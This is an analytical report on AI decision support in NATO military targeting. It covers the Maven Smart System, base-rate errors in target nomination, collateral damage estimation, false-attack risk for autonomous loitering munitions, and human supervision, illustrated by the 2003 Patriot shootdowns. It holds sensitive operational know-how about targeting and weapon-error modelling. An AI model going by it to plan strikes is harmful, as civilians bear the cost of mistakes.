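NATO's Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, as saying that the Alliance may now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". SIGNAL Media reported that the system reached this status after an exercise that tested automated scripting and the response of an opposing force. Such a test provides little evidence of how often the software misidentifies civilian vehicles as military ones.

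The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds the word "technical" to "full operational capability". The Bulgarian news site Actualno.com, in *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина* (2026), takes this to mean that NATO has accredited the system for its classified network, but that some data feeds and trained staff are still missing. Actualno.com is a second-hand source, but its reading fits a NATO vice admiral's remark, quoted by Janes, that the Alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

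NATO's 2021 doctrine keeps target folders and lists in the NATO Joint Targeting System, which is separate from Maven. NCIA's announcement does not explain how the two exchange data. A staff that uses both has to know which one holds the authoritative list and how quickly changes in one reach the other. If a board removes a warehouse from the joint target list at 02:00 and Maven still displays it as valid at 03:00, people working from Maven may still treat it as a target.

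Allies also differ about relying on Palantir. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on *The Times*, reports that France and Germany are sceptical, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands have adopted the company's products. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British arm, said that in a war with Russia all target selection would depend on Maven. He has a commercial interest in that claim. If he is right, allies who check each other's work will often see the same processed data, so an ally with a separate system would make a better reviewer.

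### What the claims about speed measure

The most widely repeated figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps reportedly matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The study does not define performance or give an error rate for the comparison, and the most realistic exercises involved live fire at practice targets.

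The figure of 20 also leaves out much of the labour. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the system. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. To copy what the corps did, a staff that cuts its targeting cell to 20 people would also need ready access to those developers.

The claim became less precise as others repeated it. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) reports that NATO's new system lets 20 to 50 soldiers analyse battlefield data that once required hundreds or thousands. Forsal.pl reports that work that took many hours can now take a few minutes. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.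 None of these accounts explains how the gain was measured.

An officer said soldiers could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, C4ISRNET reported in August 2024. Army leaders also hope that a system like Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

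NATO also has advocates of higher volume. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article by the retired British air vice-marshal Hart (2025), appeared in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military centre in Germany. NATO struggled to engage 20 to 30 targets a day during the Libya operation in 2011, and a war against an equal opponent would require hundreds. Hart wants a more than tenfold increase in capacity without more staff. For some tactical targets, he accepts that the system may act without direct human involvement.

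Hart's account of the shortage is persuasive. Targeting specialists need formal training and accreditation, and a headquarters could not find ten times as many of them in the first week of a war. But the article gives no test results for the tenfold increase, and Hart advises Oracle, which sells the cloud computing his design requires. If the number of targets grows tenfold and the staff doesn't grow, they can spend only a tenth as much time on each target. Software can safely reduce the time they spend copying and searching, but it is dangerous to cut the time they spend questioning the result.

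### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

How much doubt is warranted depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Consider invented figures for the occupied district. Software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- 95% of 100 real targets gives 95 correct nominations, with 5 missed.
- 2% of 9,900 other objects gives 198 false nominations.
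- Of 293 nominations in total, 95 are real, or about 32%.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this software finds 95% of targets, even though about two out of three of its nominations are wrong. The software may give the missile label on the warehouse lorries a score of 0.95, but that means a 95% chance that the lorries carry missiles only if someone has calibrated the score in a similar area.

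The share of nominations that are real also changes during a war. If the force destroys 80 of the 100 targets and the other objects stay where they are, the same software will find 19 of the remaining 20 targets and still flag 198 objects that are not targets, so only about one nomination in eleven will be real. Reviewers who learned how far to trust the software during the first week would trust it too much by the third week.

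Reviewing 293 nominations takes about 49 hours at ten minutes each, or about five hours at one minute each. Suppose, again using invented figures, that reviewers catch nine out of ten false nominations when they have ten minutes and half when they have one. The slower review then leaves about 20 false targets among the 95 real ones, and the faster review leaves 99. A later section covers experiments with real reviewers.

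The staff could make the software stricter by raising its threshold. If it then found only 80% of real targets but wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-targets, it would produce 80 correct nominations and about 50 false ones. Reviewing each nomination for ten minutes would take about 22 hours in total, but the software would miss 20 real targets instead of 5. Missed missile batteries endanger aircrews and false nominations endanger civilians, so the commander should choose the threshold rather than leave it to a technician alone.

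By the same arithmetic, Hart's tenfold increase, to 200 to 300 real targets a day, would require a staff to review roughly 600 to 900 nominations a day at the original rates. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 100 to 150 hours, or 13 to 19 people reviewing for eight hours each. A large headquarters could find that many people, but they would complete only a first look at each nomination and none of the later development.

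Published strike totals are a poor guide to review time. War on the Rocks divides a day by the thousand strikes widely reported for the recent war between the United States and Iran, and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that targets are reviewed one at a time. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each strike, and staffs can prepare many targets before a war. To measure review time, an investigator needs to know when each reviewer opened and closed each target folder.

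### How validation fails, and how a staff can notice

Target records often look more current than the evidence in them. Suppose the attacker stored missiles in a warehouse in March and removed them in May. A satellite image from June confirms the building's location, and the software marks the whole record "updated in June". Staff can recognize this problem by a recent update date on a record whose evidence of function is much older. They should date the evidence for function and location separately in the target folder and set a maximum age for each. Evidence about a missile depot may need a fresh check within days, unlike evidence about a concrete bridge. If the evidence of the warehouse's function has expired, the warehouse goes back to target development.

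Several records can also come from one observation. For example, a drone crew reports missile lorries, an analyst enters the report in a national database, and an ally imports the entry. A language model may then count the report and its two copies as three sources that agree. Identical coordinates, wording or spelling mistakes are signs that records share an origin. SHAPE derives NATO's own database mainly from an American one, so agreement between the two may confirm nothing. A reviewer should trace each record to the original sensor or witness and count those instead of the records.

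If a second sensor with the same error rates made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about 90 real nominations and 4 false ones. But if both systems learned from the same images and made the same mistakes, all 198 false nominations would remain.

A missing no-strike entry is harder to notice, because nothing appears on the screen. For example, a clinic may have moved into a house 150 metres from the warehouse after the last update of the list. Planners should suspect a gap when a district with thousands of inhabitants has no listed clinic, school or place of worship. Staff can compare the list with information from the host nation, health authorities and aid organisations. They should match entries by location as well as name, since one building may appear under several spellings. They can also search around each target for signs of protected use, whatever the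 list contains.

When success is measured by the number of targets approved, validation can become a matter of counting approvals. One sign is that briefings report how many targets the board cleared but not how many it rejected or why. Other signs are review times that are equally short for a tank and a warehouse, and a rejection rate that falls as the backlog grows. In the invented example, only 32% of the nominations are real, so a first reviewer who approves 90% of them must be approving many false ones. A high approval rate at the board itself may be harmless if quality control has already removed most of the mistakes.

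Staffs can test for this by slipping nominations they know to be false into the queue, marked so that none can reach a weapon. They can also have a second team review a random sample without seeing the first decision. If the reviewers fall behind, the safest response is to let nominations wait or set the software to produce fewer.

Reviewing nominations cannot reveal what the software left out. A War on the Rocks article describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. A staff can check for omissions by examining a random sample of unflagged objects and asking analysts to nominate targets without the software. The article also proposes a second AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. That could help busy reviewers, for instance by pointing out that nobody has confirmed the missiles since March. But if the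 second system draws on the same database, it will also lack any record of the clinic.

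## Choosing the weapon and estimating civilian harm

Once a board has validated a target, the staff looks for a lawful and effective way to act against it that harms as few civilians as possible. This is capabilities analysis, the third phase of NATO's targeting cycle. In the fourth phase, the commander prioritizes the targets and assigns them to components. If a loitering munition has to find a target radar by itself, the estimate of civilian harm from these two phases may be the last one anyone makes before it strikes.

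### Matching a weapon to a radar

The staff starts from the effect it needs. In the loitering-munition example, the radars must be silent at 06:00. Jamming could achieve that without wounding anyone, if a jamming aircraft is free and can get close enough. The munitions can wreck an antenna with a small warhead. Crewed aircraft can fire anti-radar missiles, but at more risk to their crews. NATO asks the staff to recommend a combination of actions, so the staff could propose jamming most of the district and sending munitions only where jamming is too weak.

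In weaponeering, specialists work out the warhead, fuze, aimpoint and number of shots for each weapon. They reject any weapon that cannot produce the intended effect, or that the force cannot use within the law and the commander's limits. Their judgement applies to only one mission, because munitions that suit farmland at night may be unsuitable for a road junction at noon.

Roorda (2015) observes in *NATO's Targeting Process* that because weapons are scarce, staffs quite often pick targets to suit the weapons they have, rather than choosing weapons to suit the targets. If their munitions recognised only two models of radar, staffs working this way would leave a third model untouched even if it were the greatest danger to the aircraft.

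In the fourth phase, NATO has the staff brief the commander on the choice of weapon if required, particularly when the staff cannot reduce the collateral damage. If the weapon will search for targets autonomously, the staff should brief the commander every time, because the commander will not see the individual attacks beforehand. The unit may also repeat the weaponeering during mission planning to fit the munitions it has. If it loads a larger warhead, the earlier collateral damage estimate no longer applies, and the mission should go back to whoever approved it.

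### How analysts estimate collateral damage

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage. It uses the American one unless the operation's targeting directive specifies another. The current edition dates from 2018 and is classified, as Defense Daily, an American trade publication, notes. The Pentagon has released its predecessor, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which is built around five questions:

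1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Suppose a reconnaissance flight has found one radar, 120 metres from a farmhouse. To answer the second question, a certified analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius in a table. This distance combines the reach of the warhead with the likely errors in aiming and in the target's coordinates. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the aimpoint. If the farmhouse is outside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. If it is inside, the estimate is "high" and the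 analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed data and places tighter restrictions on the weapon.

At the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the circle so that an unprotected person standing outside it has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, which means people outside can still be hurt. At the fourth level, the test is whether the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. The analyst estimates casualties only at the fifth level, using tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building. Each added restriction can make the attack less likely to work or more dangerous for the attackers, so the commander has to balance those risks against the risk to civilians.

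The method leaves out some of what matters most in the example. Analysts do not account for secondary explosions, such as burning fuel, or for passing cars and pedestrians whose presence they cannot predict, and they assume that the weapon works as designed. The standard radii assume rolling ground and soft soil, so the real radius can be significantly larger on flat, open land such as the farmland around the radars. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimates "perishable" and warn commanders not to mistake them for ground truth. These gaps are good reasons for NATO's rule that the estimate should "aid and not replace" the judgement of the commander who approves the attack.

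The published method covers weapons in the American inventory. If a European ally owns the munitions, the staff needs that ally's data on the warhead and the weapon's accuracy. NATO acknowledges that such data typically stays with the states that use the weapon and may not be available to other members. The ally's analysts could estimate the harm themselves, but the commander would then rely on a figure that the headquarters cannot check.

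It is also unclear how much of this routine would be usable in a large war. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* cautions that US procedures for limiting civilian harm come mainly from counter-insurgency, and that many would be unworkable against an opponent of similar strength because of the number of attacks, their pace and the enemy's efforts to corrupt the information used to plan them. The 2015 method already includes a quicker "field" estimate for urgent targets. Decision-support software could speed up the formal estimate by measuring distances, looking up radii and warning the analyst when people gather near a target. Analysts would then have more time to check the inputs, such as whether anyone still lives in the farmhouse.

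### The chance of attacking the wrong vehicle

This method does not fit the munitions in the example, because nobody has identified a particular radar when the commander approves the search. Civilians may be near a real radar when a munition hits it, and analysts can estimate that harm once they have a location. Civilians may also be in a vehicle that the software mistakes for a radar. The standard estimate omits this second group because it starts with a target that someone has already identified.

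A staff can estimate the second risk separately. Suppose that 300 civilian vehicles pass through the square during the search, and that the software wrongly matches one in every thousand vehicles it inspects. Since the plan requires both a signal and an image, a wrong match could occur when a munition attributes a real radar's signal to a similar-looking lorry nearby. The chance that the software gets all 300 vehicles right is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one wrong match is about 26%. If the search covered a quarter of the area, with 75 vehicles, that chance would fall to about 7%.

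*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives a general form of this calculation. The false attack rate per square kilometre is the density of objects that the software might mistake for targets, multiplied by the probability that it mistakes any one of them. The probability of searching an area without a false attack is e^(−rate × area). In the example, three vehicles per square kilometre and one error per thousand vehicles give a rate of 0.003. Over 100 square kilometres, the probability of no false attack is e^(−0.3), which is again 74%.

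Both calculations assume the errors are independent, and the example also assumes even traffic and one inspection per vehicle. The table shows what happens when those conditions change. All the figures are invented.

| Search | Inspections | Wrong matches per 1,000 inspections | Chance of at least one wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 300 | 1 | 26% |
| Quarter of the square, average traffic | 75 | 1 | 7% |
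| Quarter of the square that contains the main road | 200 | 1 | 18% |
| Whole square, each vehicle inspected five times | 1,500 | 1 | 78% |
| Whole square, in mist | 300 | 10 | 95% |
| Quarter of the square, in mist | 75 | 10 | 53% |

The 78% applies only if each new look at a vehicle carries an independent chance of error. If the software always classifies the same lorry the same way, five looks carry the same 26% risk as one. The actual risk is probably between these figures, since a munition that returns from another direction captures a partly different image.

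Mist is a shared cause of error because it affects every inspection on the same morning. Suppose the software makes no mistakes on nine mornings out of ten, but makes ten per thousand inspections on the tenth, when there is mist. Its average is still one per thousand. Over many mornings, the chance of at least one wrong match in the whole square is about 10%, compared with 26% if the error rate were the same every morning. But on the misty morning the chance is 95%, with three wrong matches on average. Several munitions may also make the same mistake within minutes, before the operator can recall them. A commander who knows that mist is forecast should use the error rate for mist, because the average rate is far too low for that morning.

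Shared causes of error also make one munition less useful as a check on another. In an example by Jacques, a munition mistakes 10% of the harmless objects it meets for targets, but it misidentifies some kinds of object more often than others. Once one munition has misidentified an object, a second has a 14.5% chance of doing the same, because the object is probably one of the kinds that are often misidentified. Requiring two munitions to identify the same object as a target would still prevent most false attacks, but about 45% more would get through than a planner who assumed independent errors would expect. Jacques recommends sending munitions along offset paths or from different directions to make their errors less alike.

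### Four ways to plan for an unknown location

A planner can estimate the harm at the worst point where the munitions could attack. There is a precedent in the American method, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff give a facility with several aimpoints the highest result from any of them. In the example, the worst permitted point might be the yard of a farmhouse where five people are asleep. If an analyst expects three casualties there, the whole search exceeds the authority of an air component commander who may approve only two.

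Giving up the search because of one yard would be wasteful, and the American method for moving targets offers an alternative. Analysts can draw a circle around each building near a target's possible route and treat the estimate of civilian harm as low while the target stays outside the circles. A planner can do the same with every inhabited building in the search area. Suppose the warhead's effects reach 100 metres, the munition's position may be wrong by 40 metres and the map by 30. Analysts combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 50 metres here. Adding this to the 100 metres gives each circle a radius of 150 metres. For 40 isolated farmhouses, the circles cover about 2.8 square kilometres, or 3% of the area outside the town zone.

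The staff also uses this distance to finalise the size of the town zone, which the plan had provisionally set at 2 km by 2 km. Wherever houses stand closer than 150 metres to the zone's edge, the staff has to move the edge outwards. The enemy can exploit such exclusions by parking radars in farmyards. Because farmhouses and radars both need roads, the circles will probably protect more than 3% of the radars. The circles don't protect a driver on the open road whose lorry the software mistakes for a radar.

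An estimate for the whole area includes that driver. Suppose the munitions attack four real radars, with 0.1 expected civilian casualties each, and a wrong match would kill or injure two people on average. The radars contribute 0.4 expected casualties and the 0.3 expected wrong matches contribute 0.6, for a total of one. A standard estimate would leave out the wrong matches, which account for more than half of that total. The commander can compare the total with the expected harm from crewed aircraft or artillery. However, it does not show the expected harm at the farmyard, so the staff also needs the worst-point estimate. Entering the square as a single "area target" would not help, because the American method would then place every building in the square inside the hazard area.

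A third possibility is to restrict the search. Searching only a quarter of the square would, on average, cover less traffic but also fewer radars. Searching the other three quarters on later nights, with similar traffic, would bring the overall chance of at least one wrong match back to 26%. Restrictions work better when they are based on what the staff knows about civilian life. If 200 of the 300 vehicles belong to people who set out for work after 05:30, ending the search then would reduce the chance from 26% to about 10%, but would also remove the last 20 minutes in which the munitions may dive.

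The planner can also require a person to confirm each target. The location is then known before the attack, so someone can make an ordinary field estimate and notice the farmhouse. An operator who rejected nine out of ten wrong matches would lower the chance of a mistaken attack from 26% to about 3%, though real operators may not do that well under pressure. Confirmation also needs a working data link, and some radars will move while the operator is looking.

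For this mission, combining autonomous attack with operator confirmation seems best. The munitions could attack on their own in open farmland until 05:30. After that, and at any time within 150 metres of a house, they would need the operator's confirmation. If the link failed, they would be unable to make only the attacks where a person's judgement is most valuable. The munitions must be able to apply this rule by location and time, and the staff would have to test this.

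### What test evidence a commander needs

All these estimates depend on an error rate that someone has to measure. A supplier's claim of "99.9% accuracy" is of little use by itself, because it may be an average over objects and conditions that won't occur on the mission. The false attack rate also depends on what the weapon is searching for and where. Jacques contrasts searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with searching for a command van around a motorway junction, where there would be many more false attacks.

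Engineers record such results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares what each object was with how the software classified it. The commander does not need the whole table, but somebody on the staff should read the entries for civilian vehicles that are common in the district. If the software mistakes one mobile crane in five for a radar but never makes that mistake with a car, its average score will look excellent in a test with many cars and few cranes. The same software would be dangerous near the civil airfield if builders had parked cranes there.

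To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong matches is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent inspections of civilian vehicles without a wrong match. A perfect result on 300 vehicles only shows that the rate is probably below one in a hundred. At a rate of one in a hundred, the chance of at least one wrong match in the example is 95%. A hundred pictures of each of 30 lorries do not count as 3,000 independent inspections, because they repeat the same shapes.

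Testers can gather much of this evidence without firing anything, by carrying the sensor over suitable terrain on an aircraft and recording what the software would have attacked. Shortly before the mission, the unit could similarly fly a few unarmed munitions over the district and have analysts check every match. That would produce too few inspections to measure how often a rare error occurs, and it might warn the enemy, but it could reveal a common local vehicle that the software mistakes for a radar.

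Staffs need separate test results for different light and weather conditions, since the search begins in the dark and ends around dawn. They can use these results to set operating limits. If nobody has tested the camera in visibility below 3 km, the plan should forbid a launch when forecast visibility is below that, and make mist a reason for recall.

Resistance to decoys is part of the estimate of civilian harm, because an enemy who knows the target criteria can put a decoy beside a school and so choose where the munition strikes. A decoy in an empty field wastes one munition. Tests against decoys need an opposing team that is free to build whatever it thinks will fool the software.

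An update can make all of this evidence out of date. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic tests against an adversary that adapts, and for further testing after changes to a system, but it sets no acceptable error rate. Testers can sensibly start by rerunning the old tests on the new version. They should compare results for each type of vehicle, because the average may improve while results for one kind of lorry get worse. They also need new test cases, since developers may have tuned the update to the old ones.

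Roorda points out that a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because its responses are harder to foresee. That caution is reasonable until the staff has test results from similar conditions. For a mission near civilians, a simple munition with well-measured faults may be a better choice than an advanced one whose behavior its users cannot predict.

The harm estimates need checking against real attacks. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American method this way. If the method overestimates civilian casualties in some situations, commanders give up attacks they could have made. Recalibration could also correct underestimates. A new munition has no past attacks to compare with, so the commander should ask for a range instead of a single figure. In the example, a rate of one to three wrong matches per thousand inspections gives a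 26% to 59% chance of at least one wrong match.

### Why proportionality remains a judgement

Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm would cover only one side of the proportionality test, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit of measurement. An analyst who reports that the search has one expected civilian casualty still cannot calculate how many casualties a safer crossing is worth, because that depends on the crossing's purpose and on the other ways to achieve it.

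The same expected number of casualties can also describe very different risks. A mission that will almost certainly injure one farmer and a mission with a 2% chance of hitting a coach with fifty passengers both have one expected casualty, but a commander may reasonably accept one and refuse the other. A lawyer could treat mistaken attacks as a matter of verifying the target and leave them out of the proportionality assessment. The commander still needs to know about the risk of such attacks, because the same decision puts those civilians in danger.

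Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 method, a decision went to a higher commander if expected casualties exceeded a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The Pentagon dropped this value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such cut-offs in Defense Daily, arguing that they force officials to discuss what harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. That is a benefit, provided that nobody treats the number as the amount of harm they are permitted to cause.

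Roorda argues that the law does not require an autonomous weapon to weigh proportionality, which critics often say a machine cannot do. People have to make sure that the effects of an attack are lawful, and they can do so when they make the last decision that influences those effects. For the munitions, that is the launch or, where the link works, the last chance to recall them. According to Roorda, the person deciding has to know the situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon strikes, how reliable the intelligence is, and which legal and operational limits apply.

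This answers the objection for a short search over farmland, where a person can know most of those things well enough. It is less convincing for a long search, during which both the military advantage and the danger to civilians can change. If the headquarters cancels the crossing at 05:00, destroying a radar gains much less, but the family in the nearest farmhouse is in just as much danger. The plan already makes a cancelled crossing a reason for recall. The commander's approval should also state the advantage that justified the risk, so that the operator can recognise other events that remove it.

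## Carrying out the attack

Once the loitering munitions take off, the operator and the air component staff have two hours to apply the plan to whatever they find. They have no time to reopen questions the boards have settled, but they can learn things nobody knew during planning, such as where the radars are and who is near them. Whether they can act on that knowledge depends on how much of the attack the plan leaves to the munitions.

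### From finding a target to judging the result

Component commands handle dynamic targets through the seven-step loop that begins with "find". The middle column of the table follows NATO's account of each step. NATO does not assign any step to software, so the last column is an inference.

| Step | What a person decides | What a machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Whether a detection deserves more attention or a change to the plan | Scan video and radio signals, and flag possible radars |
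| Fix | What the object is, where it is, and how long the force has to act | Combine readings from several sensors and calculate coordinates |
| Track | Which sensors stay on the object, and whether the identification still holds | Follow the object, and warn if it disappears or people approach |
| Target | Whether the attack meets every legal and military limit, and which weapon to use; final approval | Check distances and exclusion zones, and propose a weapon |
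| Engage | Whether to let the attack continue | Guide the weapon, and break off if a preset condition fails |
| Exploit | Whether to use the opening that the attack creates | Point out a gap in the enemy's radar coverage |
| Assess | Whether the attack worked, and whether to repeat it | Compare signals and images from before and after |

Approval normally comes after sensors have fixed and tracked a particular object. A munition armed over open farmland is approved to attack before it takes off, and it may go from finding a radar to hitting it in less than a minute. This weakens tracking more than any other step. NATO wants sensors to follow a target continuously until the attack is over, both to keep the identification current and to learn how nearby civilians behave. The munition's camera shows only the radar and a little ground around it, so it cannot show that a family left the farmhouse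 ten minutes ago and is walking towards the radar. An operator might know this from another munition's video, if someone is watching it.

At the exploit step, software can flag an opening, but people decide whether to use it. For example, if the radars go silent at 04:40, the air component could send the aircraft across early. NATO advises staffs to identify such openings during planning so that a branch plan is ready.

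Land forces commonly use a shorter sequence: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Most of the work comes in the "decide" step, when the staff chooses the types of target, the areas to search and the accuracy it needs from its sensors. NATO still requires the force to positively identify the target after detection and to satisfy all legal and collateral damage limits before delivery begins. But a staff might treat the "decide" step as permission for the whole attack, because approving an autonomous search involves similar choices.

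Special forces mostly use a third sequence: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, and disseminate. It suits attacks on networks of people, in which a unit often asks for permission after it has detected the target.

### Time-sensitive targets

Some targets are so dangerous or valuable, and visible so briefly, that the force cannot wait for a board to meet. NATO calls these time-sensitive targets. A loaded ballistic missile launcher is one example. The joint task force commander designates them in advance, within the target sets that the Council has approved, and defines exactly what counts as one. The commander also keeps the number of categories small, because the force cannot prioritize targets if all of them are urgent.

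The staff then writes a matrix with one row for each type of target. Each row lists who may approve the attack, the target's priority, the desired effect, the applicable rules of engagement, the risk to friendly forces, the authorised level of collateral damage and who must help identify the target. In NATO's sample matrix, a loaded launcher takes priority over every planned target. If allied forces or key infrastructure are within its range, the force attacks it immediately with any available asset. An opposing political leader has a lower priority, and action against one must not disrupt the most important planned attacks.

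The matrix saves time because staff officers no longer have to work out who decides and how much risk that person may accept. Someone still has to judge whether the vehicle on the screen is a loaded launcher. NATO also wants a legal adviser and a political adviser to be available, and it warns that diverting an aircraft leaves another task undone. If a target is exceptionally dangerous, the commander may accept more risk and allow an attack as soon as sensors detect the target, provided the attack is lawful.

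The radars in the example belong to a missile system that could threaten the crossing, so the staff could give them a row too. With that row, the air component could redirect a crewed aircraft without asking for new authority if one radar is still transmitting at 05:45. Loading the row into a munition would be much harder, because NATO's sample allows an attack on a high-threat missile system that "poses or soon will pose" a threat to planned flights, and no sensor on the munition can measure whether a system meets that condition.

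### The pilot who never sees the target

Being in the cockpit does not always give a pilot a better view. In *Autonomous weapons*, an article on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound at night, in cloud and heavy rain. The pilot's bombs use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. Ekelhof's research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

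Before take-off, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended weapons, the aimpoint and the weather forecast. Other people have already decided that the compound is a lawful target and judged that the risk to civilians is low if the pilot follows the prescribed precautions.

Because so much is already settled, the pilot has little left to do in the seven-step loop. "Find" means flying to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. "Fix" would normally include looking at the target, but the weather prevents this, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier validation. Tracking is trivial because a compound does not move. When the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to request approval in flight. The bomb's computer indicates when to release, the pilot presses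 the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report little more than that the bomb hit.

The pilot can refuse to release the bomb, perhaps because of a navigation fault, coordinates that do not match the package, or a radio order to abandon the attack. But if a bus full of civilians has stopped beside the compound, the pilot will not see it, and once the bomb is falling, its guidance will take it to the coordinates anyway. Ekelhof notes that in urgent missions commanders pass on only as much information as the attack requires, sometimes without naming the type of target, so the pilot may know even less. She concludes that control is spread across everyone who worked on the attack, and that judging it by the pilot's last action alone is misleading.

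As in the F-16 case, a munition that searches for radars attacks without anyone looking at the object. But in the F-16 case, analysts had studied the particular compound, and their work remained valid because the compound stayed where it was. For the munition, analysts have studied only a type of radar and the area to be searched. The F-16 case is therefore a good precedent for attacking a fixed object unseen but a weak one for letting software decide which object to attack.

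### Three ways to divide the work

A force can require a person to approve every engagement, let a person supervise the weapon and stop it, or let the weapon act alone within set limits. Military writers describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Outlook India says these are not agreed legal categories, and how much control a person really has depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can intervene before the attack.

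Approval of each engagement works when sightings are few and the approver knows something that the software does not. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, describes interceptor drones that guide themselves once an operator has selected an incoming drone and ordered the attack. The loitering munitions would be a harder test of this arrangement. If the enemy turned on every radar and decoy at once, all twelve munitions might send approval requests within three minutes. An operator who spent one minute on each would reach the last after about twelve minutes, when a lorry could be 8 km away. A long wait for the oldest request is therefore an early sign that the arrangement is failing. Another sign is that the operator approves requests faster as the queue grows, although the pictures are no clearer.

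A person can also approve the wrong target when there is no queue. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the enemy was in the same place. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped him, though he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat.

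Whether a supervising operator can stop an attack depends on the time between the weapon's warning and its impact. Suppose a munition alerts the operator when it begins a 200 km/h dive from 1.5 km away, 27 seconds before impact. An operator who needs ten seconds to look, five to decide and two to send the order can stop it with ten seconds to spare. If two munitions dive together and the operator deals with them one after the other, the order to stop the second arrives after 34 seconds, about seven seconds too late. The staff could make the munitions circle for a minute after each match, which would give the operator more time but also give the radar crew a chance to notice them.

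In exercises, late stop orders are a clear sign that supervision is failing. During operations, the staff should also worry if an operator has never stopped an attack. Either the weapon makes no mistakes or the operator might be unable to recognise one in time.

A weapon that acts alone needs surroundings where little can change and few civilian objects resemble the target. Ramos accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but rejects them for ground combat among civilians. Open farmland at four in the morning falls between those cases, so the plan tightly limits how long and where the munitions can operate.

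Since nobody is watching the weapon, evidence of failure has to come from another sensor. For example, a listening post might still pick up two of the four expected radars after four munitions have exploded, which means at least two munitions missed or hit something else. Without the listening post, the staff would probably record four successes. The right response is to stop arming munitions until someone has found out what the first four hit.

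### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human approval did not prevent Patriot batteries from mistakenly destroying a British and an American fighter and killing three aircrew during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In another incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked a US fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar in response. Fox News reported that Patriot batteries also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion.

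The best public account concerns the British aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003 and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired on the Tornado.

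The British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. Several of them had little to do with that final minute:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
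- The battery could have used a second identification code, but its crew had not received the current settings.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

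The board judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. The crew did not have the benefit of hindsight, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Better information would have made waiting safer. The Tornado was flying as one of a pair, and the other aircraft's identification equipment worked. The Cove, an Australian Army site, concludes that a crew who knew this and that the pair was following the published airspace rules would have been more likely to override the computer.

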